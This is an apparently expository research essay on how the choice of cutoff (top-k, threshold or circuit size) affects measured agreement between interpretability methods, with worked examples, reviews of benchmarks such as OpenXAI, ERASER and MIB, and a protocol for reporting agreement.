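An average can't show where in the rankings two methods agree. Suppose two pairs of methods rank seven items. In pair P, one method ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f, g and the other ranks them a, c, d, b, e, g, f. In pair Q, one method ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f, g and the other ranks them b, a, c, d, e, f, g.

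| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap fraction, pair P | 1 | .50 | .67 | 1 | 1 | .83 | 1 | .86 |
| Overlap fraction, pair Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .86 |

The averages are exactly equal, but only pair P agrees on the top item. The range of cutoffs can also change which pair looks better. From k = 1 to 3, pair P averages 0.72 and pair Q 0.67, but from k = 2 to 7, pair P averages 0.83 and pair Q 1.

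The range of k isn't always clear from a published description. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) presents software for testing explanation methods. For logistic regression, it compares each explanation with the model's own coefficients and reports the area under the feature agreement curve for "all possible values of K". If this were an average over every k, random explanations would be expected to score 0.52 on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, and 0.54 on Adult Income, which has 13. The reported scores were 0.149 and 0.188.

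Both figures are consistent with an average over only the top quarter of features. k would then range from 1 to 6 on HELOC, where the chance level would be 0.152, and from 1 to 4 on Adult Income, where it would be 0.192. The range affects how to interpret the other scores. SHAP's score of 0.195 on HELOC is slightly better than chance if k stops at 6, but far worse than chance if k goes up to 23.

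Another area measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is useful when people have marked the correct items. *ERASER* (2019) is a collection of text datasets in which annotators marked the words that support each label. For methods that score each word, the benchmark lowers a threshold through the scores and calculates precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of selected words that annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the method selected. The area under the curve summarizes the results across all thresholds, and for long texts its chance level is about the proportion of words that annotators marked.

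Using this area to compare two methods still requires one cutoff, because one method has to replace the annotator as the source of correct answers. In the eight-token example, a researcher could treat method B's top-k set as the correct answer and calculate average precision, a standard estimate of the area, for method A's ranking. For k from 1 to 5, the average precision is 0.50, 1, 0.87, 0.95 and 1. These values vary less than J does, but they still depend on k.

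### Areas over circuit sizes

Circuit researchers use areas to compare how well different methods find the parts of a model that matter for a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, say they don't want the threshold to affect such comparisons. They measure the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for an altered prompt, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference, and 1 means that it recovers all of it. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

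The benchmark calculates f for circuits that contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the model's connections. One summary score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so values of f above 1 improve it. The other, circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so any departure from the full model's behaviour makes it worse. A perfect CMD is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that used the same two scores.

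Mueller and colleagues estimate the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Because the sizes are unevenly spaced, the points get very different weights:

| Connections kept | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% |
| 2 to 10% (three sizes) | 13.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The last point is the full model, whose faithfulness is always 1. A method that recovers nothing at any smaller size therefore has a CMD of 0.75, the same score random circuits got for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI).

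The smallest circuits hardly affect CMD. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent of the connections is about 325, roughly the size of many circuits that researchers try to interpret. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size, but were perfect from 2 per cent upwards, would have a CMD of only 0.014. The best scores on IOI for the four language models range from 0.01 to 0.03, so CMD alone can't show whether those methods find good small circuits. With circuit size on a logarithmic scale, the same method would score 0.38.

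Different failures can also produce the same area. A method has a CMD of 0.034 if it recovers none of the model's preference at sizes up to 2 per cent of connections and all of it at larger sizes. It has the same CMD if it recovers 91.5 per cent of the preference at 50 per cent of connections and all of it at every other size.

Results also depend on how size is defined. The benchmark counts a component as if the circuit included all of its outgoing connections, which makes circuits built from whole components look large. On IOI in GPT-2 small, integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected connections and 0.27 when it selected components. Mueller and colleagues say the higher value is probably because each component adds so many connections.

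Averaging over sizes also does not settle how to test a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the test often led to significantly different faithfulness scores. The choice of replacement signals matters when finding the circuit, too. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used signals from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used average signals. The benchmark tested both versions with signals from altered prompts, which favoured the version that had used them to find the circuit.

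### Graded and thresholded scores for the same maps

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, compared graded and thresholded measures of how well attribution maps match annotations of the relevant part of an image. They used four image sets: flat artificial shapes, three-dimensional artificial shapes, brain MRI slices and chest CT scans. They annotated each target with its region, its boundary, a box around it and a single point. They tested four methods: Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions; Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel-level detail; integrated gradients; and the plain gradient.

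They varied the cutoff over the top 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent of pixels, and measured the spread of each average score across these ten values. The effect depended on the type of measure:

- The pointing game, which asks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotation, barely changed.
- J and the share of selected pixels inside the annotation changed moderately.
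- The Hausdorff distance changed most. It finds the point in either set that is farthest from the other set, and reports that distance.

The pointing game's result follows almost directly from its definition, since the highest-scoring pixel is selected at every cutoff. The Hausdorff distance's result is hard to compare with the others because the distance has no upper limit, whereas J can't vary by more than 1. But the distance probably is sensitive to the cutoff, since a single stray pixel can change it greatly.

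Karagoz and colleagues also looked for a stable range of cutoffs for each measure, meaning one where the score stays close to its value at the 100 per cent cutoff. But that cutoff selects every pixel, or at least every pixel with a nonzero score, so a stable range may just be one where the selection is too large to distinguish important pixels from unimportant ones.

Next, they compared the top-10-per-cent version of each measure with a graded version, which for J was the weighted Jaccard index. For each attribution method, they ranked the four annotation types by average score under each version, then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The table gives the average tau for each dataset and shows which attribution method did best when the published scores are averaged over annotation types.

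| Dataset | Tau | Best method, graded | Best method, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | .67 | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Brain MRI | .42 | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Three-dimensional shapes | .42 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | −.17 | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |

The average tau of −0.17 for chest CT is consistent with no relationship between the rankings, so it does not establish a reversal. Each tau compares rankings of only four items, and if the rankings were unrelated, the average of four independent taus would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Some of the rankings also depend on near-ties. For the plain gradient on chest CT, the graded scores for the region, boundary and point annotations were 1.069, 1.064 and 1.031.

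Tau also doesn't show whether the choice of version changes which method ranks first. On chest CT, the plain gradient ranked first under both versions, even though tau was negative. On the three-dimensional shapes, where tau was 0.42, integrated gradients ranked first under the graded version and last under the top-10-per-cent version.

Some of these changes may come from differences in the formulas. For example, the graded Hausdorff distance is measured only from the annotation to the explanation, while the thresholded one is measured in both directions. But the share of the explanation inside the annotation has the same formula in both versions, apart from the cutoff. For integrated gradients on the three-dimensional shapes with region annotations, this share was 1.49 standard deviations above the average of the four methods in the graded version and at least 0.49 below it in the top-10-per-cent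 version. The most likely reason is that integrated gradients put most of its score on a few points inside the shape, and the top 10 per cent also included many low-scoring points outside it.

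## How a tuned cutoff can create or conceal agreement, and how to guard against it

Researchers who measure agreement at several cutoffs often report only one result. If the size of the result influences which one they report, the published figure will be too high or too low, even if every calculation is correct.

### Choosing one cutoff out of several

Some selection is deliberate. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) showed how easily an analyst could search for a model whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. For each of 23 tabular datasets, they ran an automated model search for an hour and kept the models that were more accurate than a standard random forest. They then checked whether the forest's most important feature, according to SHAP, was still among each model's top three. The feature stayed in the top three for every model they kept on about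 a third of the datasets, and fell out for almost all of them on a similar share. An analyst who wanted to play down the feature could report a model that ranked it lower and defend the choice on accuracy.

Researchers can also select a cutoff without meaning to mislead. Suppose a researcher compares two methods at k = 5, 10 and 20, finds the results at 5 erratic, and reports 20 because it looks more stable. Overlap is probably also higher at 20, partly by chance, but the reader sees only one value of k and a sensible reason for choosing it. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues gave figures only for k = 20 but at least disclosed that they had tried four other values.

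Reasons given after a choice are hard to check. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a model's decision. In one example, a lender has refused a woman a loan. The explanation that changes the fewest features changes her income and her gender. To avoid revealing that gender mattered, the lender gives her an explanation that changes her income, job type and age. It then claims to rank explanations by overall distance, a standard criterion that narrowly favors this one (1.025 against 1.044).

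Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell a cherry-picked choice from an innocent one. They recommend setting standard procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Researchers have similar freedom when choosing a cutoff, since they can defend k = 2, k = 5 or a quarter of the tokens by pointing to users, human annotations or earlier papers.

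### How often selection produces a match

Suppose one method ranks eight items in order from a to h, and a second method ranks them at random. The second method's top three places can be filled in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 equally likely ways. Six of these contain a, b and c in some order, so the two top-3 sets match completely 6/336, or 1.8 per cent, of the time.

Now suppose the researcher will accept a complete match at k = 1, 2 or 3. The table counts each arrangement once, at the first cutoff where the sets match.

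| First complete match | Second method's first three places | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | a, then any two others | 42 |
| k = 2 | b, a, then any other | 6 |
| k = 3 | b, c, a or c, a, b or c, b, a | 3 |

The total is 51 out of 336, or 15.2 per cent, more than eight times the figure for k = 3 alone. Most of the increase comes from k = 1, where unrelated methods match 12.5 per cent of the time. A reader who knew the cutoff and its chance level wouldn't be impressed by a match at k = 1, but a phrase like "the methods agreed completely on the top features" omits both. The average overlap fraction also rises, from 0.375 at k = 3 to 0.47 if the researcher reports the highest of the three values for each pair.

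Selecting the cutoff also undermines significance tests. With eight items and k between 2 and 6, only a complete match is significant at the 5 per cent level, and two unrelated rankings have at most a 3.6 per cent chance of matching completely at any single k. A researcher who tries all five cutoffs will find a significant match at one or more of them for 9.6 per cent of unrelated pairs. This is slightly below the 11.6 per cent expected from five independent tests, because the sets at neighbouring cutoffs share most of their items.

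### False agreement and false disagreement

Selection is only one of the ways in which a cutoff can distort agreement. The table lists the main ones.

| Problem | Effect on measured agreement | Example in published work |
|---|---|---|
| k is a large share of n | Raises it | Krishna and colleagues' top five of seven features |
| Both methods break ties in the same order | Raises it | Sheng and Fu's attention heads |
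| The researcher picks the cutoff with the most overlap | Raises it | None found; shown only to be possible |
| k is very small | Lowers it | Hwang and colleagues' top-three sets, which changed between runs of SHAP |
| The sets differ in size | Lowers it | Méloux and colleagues' circuit of 16 connections inside one of 28 |
| Only exact matches count | Lowers it | Kamp and colleagues' determiners and nouns |

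There seems to be no documented case of researchers searching for the cutoff at which two interpretability methods agree best and then reporting only that cutoff. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a paper that reports one cutoff looks the same whether the researchers tried one or ten.

The closest documented case involves comparing attribution maps with human annotations. Researchers locate an object in a photograph by keeping the part of the map above a threshold and drawing a box around it, then compare that box with one drawn by a person. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reviewed several years of apparent progress on this task. On one set of bird photographs, reported accuracy had risen from 49.4 per cent for the original method, class activation mapping (CAM), to 62.3 per cent.

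The papers set their thresholds in different ways. CAM's paper used 20 per cent of the highest score, another used 15 per cent, a third searched over a grid of values, and a fourth didn't discuss the threshold. Some researchers chose settings using results on the test images. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same annotated images for tuning and scored each method without relying on a single threshold. Five later methods then scored between 0.5 and 3.7 points below CAM, averaged over three datasets. Thresholds don't explain all of the lost progress, because the new protocol also equalized how much annotated data each method could use. Still, inconsistent cutoff rules can mislead a line of research without anyone intending it.

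Exact token matching can conceal agreement between methods in text. Kamp and colleagues show the top four tokens from each of six methods for a 13-token example. No two methods selected the same four, and together they selected 12 of the 13 tokens, about as many as six unrelated selections would cover. Yet most methods selected at least one token from each of the two verb phrases, "are standing" and "are unloading".

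Correlated features cause a similar problem in tables. Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, point out that a method that tests each variable separately will give two highly correlated variables similar ranks, while a method that looks for a short list may keep one and drop the other. Suppose income and spending carry nearly the same information:

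| Feature | Income | Spending | Age | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method K | .30 | .30 | .25 | .15 |
| Method L | .60 | 0 | .25 | .15 |

The top-two sets share only income, so J is 0.33. If the researcher adds the scores for income and spending together first, the two methods agree exactly.

### When a fixed cutoff is the right one

Fixing k in advance prevents selecting it based on the results, and there is a good case for a small k. Krishna and colleagues' interviews showed that people usually look at only a few top features, and Kamp and colleagues note that a low k makes explanations easier for users to digest. If a lender's letter lists four reasons, the applicant needs to know whether another method would have listed the same four, which agreement over the top ten doesn't show. Disagreement over the four matters even when the fourth and fifth features are nearly tied, because the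 applicant would still receive a different letter and might act on it.

This argument supports claims about what users see, but not general claims about the methods. If two methods differ only in how they order nearly tied fourth and fifth features, saying that they give different accounts of the model would be misleading. The researcher still has to report the agreement expected by chance. Unrelated methods that each list four reasons would share, on average, 20 per cent of them if the model has 20 features and 67 per cent if it has six.

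The case is weaker for a fixed value threshold. Choe and colleagues call fixed thresholds misleading because the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network. An earlier version of their paper, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), describes the best thresholds as "vastly different" and notes that one method tends to produce flatter maps than the others. The same threshold will therefore highlight more of the image for some methods than for others. If a product highlights everything above 0.2, overlap at 0.2 describes what its users see, but that overlap depends on how much each method highlights as well as where.

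Circuits are rarely shown to an audience that sees a fixed number of connections. A researcher might choose a size that people can inspect by hand, but several sizes would qualify, so the choice also needs support from results at other sizes.

### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Brain imaging has the same problem. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams used the same scans of 108 people to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams used the same procedure. For five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 per cent of teams reported a significant result.

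Each team also submitted whole-brain maps from before and after thresholding. Among voxels (small cubes of brain) that at least one team marked as active, the median overlap between thresholded maps was 0.00 to 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. The unthresholded maps had an average rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.52.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that the apparent disagreement came mainly from applying thresholds before comparing the maps. They plotted nine teams' results and found that most showed similar patterns at different strengths. A common threshold doesn't remove differences in strength, because it selects more voxels from a team with larger values, just as a common threshold selected different numbers of items from methods C and D. Their argument is therefore compatible with a result from the original study, in which the conclusions varied about as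 much as before when the researchers applied a single threshold rule and a single definition of each region to every team's map.

The overlap and correlation figures are also more compatible than they look. If two maps have normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, and each selects its top 1 per cent, J is only about 0.07. But some of the disagreement was real. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to those of the main group, and four of these teams had used statistical models that did not separate two effects.

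### Testing the best cutoff against shuffled data

A researcher who has tried many cutoffs can still test the best one fairly by also choosing the best cutoff for the shuffled data. Ekstrøm and colleagues suggest a version of this test that uses the largest gap between an agreement curve and its chance level, adjusted for how much the curve varies at each depth. The eight-token example from the first section shows how such a test works. Method A ranks the tokens a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, and method B ranks them b, a, e, c, d, f, g, h.

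1. List every cutoff considered, including those that won't appear in the paper. Here they are k = 1 to 5.
2. Put the cutoffs on a common scale. Complete matches are more likely by chance at some cutoffs than at others, so replace each overlap with the probability that unrelated rankings would share at least as many tokens:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
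| Probability by chance | 1 | .036 | .29 | .24 | .018 |

3. Record the smallest probability, which is .018 at k = 5.
4. Shuffle method B's scores among the tokens, rank them again, and repeat steps 2 and 3. The shuffled data may have its smallest probability at a different k.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the smallest probability is .018 or lower. If this happens in c of N shuffles, the p-value is (c + 1) / (N + 1).

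With eight tokens, the researcher can calculate the exact answer without simulation. A probability of .018 or lower requires a complete match at k = 3, 4 or 5, which happens for 47 in 1,120 unrelated pairs, or 4.2 per cent. The researcher should therefore report 4.2 per cent rather than the 1.8 per cent that applies to k = 5 alone.

The common scale in step 2 greatly affects the p-value. If the researcher took the highest overlap fraction instead, which is 1, the p-value would be 17 per cent, because unrelated methods often match at k = 1. Even with the common scale, the test is insensitive. The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.79, which unrelated rankings reach only 0.3 per cent of the time, so a set-based test can miss agreement that a rank correlation detects easily.

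Step 4 shuffles scores instead of finished rankings because of ties. Suppose two methods each give one of 1,000 features a positive score and the rest zero, and the researcher breaks ties by position. Both top-ten sets then include features 1 to 9. Random sets of ten would practically never share nine features, so shuffling the rankings makes this overlap look highly significant. If the researcher shuffles the scores and ranks them again, ties are again broken by position, and the sets share at least nine features every time. The test then correctly finds no evidence of agreement.

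The test's main weakness is its baseline. Shuffling the rankings assumes that the two methods have nothing in common, which Ekstrøm and colleagues call "quite unrealistic". They tried an alternative on four methods that ranked 3,051 genes by how well each gene distinguished two types of leukaemia. They shuffled the patients' diagnoses, ran all four methods again, and measured agreement between the new rankings. These agreed better than independently shuffled lists, because the methods tended to pick similar genes even when there was nothing real to find. The equivalent for attribution methods would be to retrain the model on shuffled labels and run both methods on it. This test is more demanding, but it needs the training data and a new training run for every repetition, which is impractical for a large language model.

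The test also corrects only for the choices it includes. If the researcher tried signed scores, absolute values and two ways of merging word pieces, the test must try all of those options on the shuffled data.

For a whole dataset, the researcher can shuffle scores within each input, average the curves, and find the best cutoff on the average curve. But with many inputs, almost any relationship becomes statistically significant. For 500 sentences of 20 tokens and a single cutoff of k = 5, the overlap fraction expected by chance is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.008. An average overlap of 0.27 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, although the methods would share hardly more tokens than unrelated methods would.

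### A protocol for reporting agreement

The first three safeguards below deal with selection, and the rest help readers find out why two methods agree or disagree.

1. Choose the main cutoff before comparing the methods, and base it on how people will use the explanations. If there is no obvious use, choose the cutoff on one part of the data and report agreement on the rest. Choe and colleagues similarly keep a small set of annotated images for tuning and reserve the test images for final scores.

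2. Plot agreement at every cutoff, with the chance level on the same axes. Readers can then see whether the main cutoff sits on an isolated peak. If the plot shows a 95 per cent band calculated separately at each cutoff, the curve for two unrelated methods will leave it somewhere more than 5 per cent of the time, so a brief excursion means little. *Region-CAM* (2025), which compares methods for locating objects, follows part of this advice. It gives results at a threshold of 35 per cent of the highest score, adds averages over the whole range, and reports that its method led at every threshold.

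3. Test any cutoff that the text singles out for high agreement with the shuffling test. Give simple baselines their own best cutoff as well. Choe and colleagues did this with a blob placed at the centre of every image, which scored 48.9 on ImageNet photographs without using the image at all, against 62.4 for CAM. A claim of unusually low agreement needs a different comparison. The researcher can run one method twice with different random seeds and see how low agreement falls at its worst cutoff. If two runs of the same method also drop to zero at k = 1, a zero between two methods is weak evidence that they disagree.

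4. Break ties at random, repeat this many times, and report the average. Sheng and Fu ask circuit researchers to state their tie-breaking rule along with the cutoff and the baseline.

5. Report the size of both sets next to J. With both sizes, readers can work out the number of shared items and the highest J that was possible.

6. Add one measure of ranking and one graded measure, chosen in advance so that they don't become further options to select from. If J is low but the rank correlation is high, near-ties at the cutoff or unequal set sizes are likely causes. If the rankings agree but the weighted Jaccard index is low, the methods probably spread their scores differently.

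7. Resample the data and recalculate the whole curve. An average over a few hundred inputs may depend on a handful of them, and the best cutoff may move from one resample to the next. Taylor and colleagues found that removing one person from a brain-imaging group of at most 47 could reduce the number of active clusters by 25 per cent. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling too, and they want researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Karagoz and colleagues likewise treat the threshold as part of the experimental set-up.

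8. Publish the scores, so that other researchers can apply a different cutoff. The 70-team study recommends sharing maps from before thresholding for the same reason. In figures, Taylor and colleagues suggest outlining the results above the threshold and fading the weaker ones instead of deleting them, which would work equally well for highlighted words or pixels.

In the eight-token example, a researcher whose display highlights two tokens could report that both methods chose the same two, and that the chance level for the overlap fraction is 0.25. The researcher would also report that agreement was zero at k = 1 and 0.67 at k = 3, that the shuffling test over k = 1 to 5 gave a p-value of 4.2 per cent, and that tau was 0.79 and the weighted Jaccard index was 0.92.
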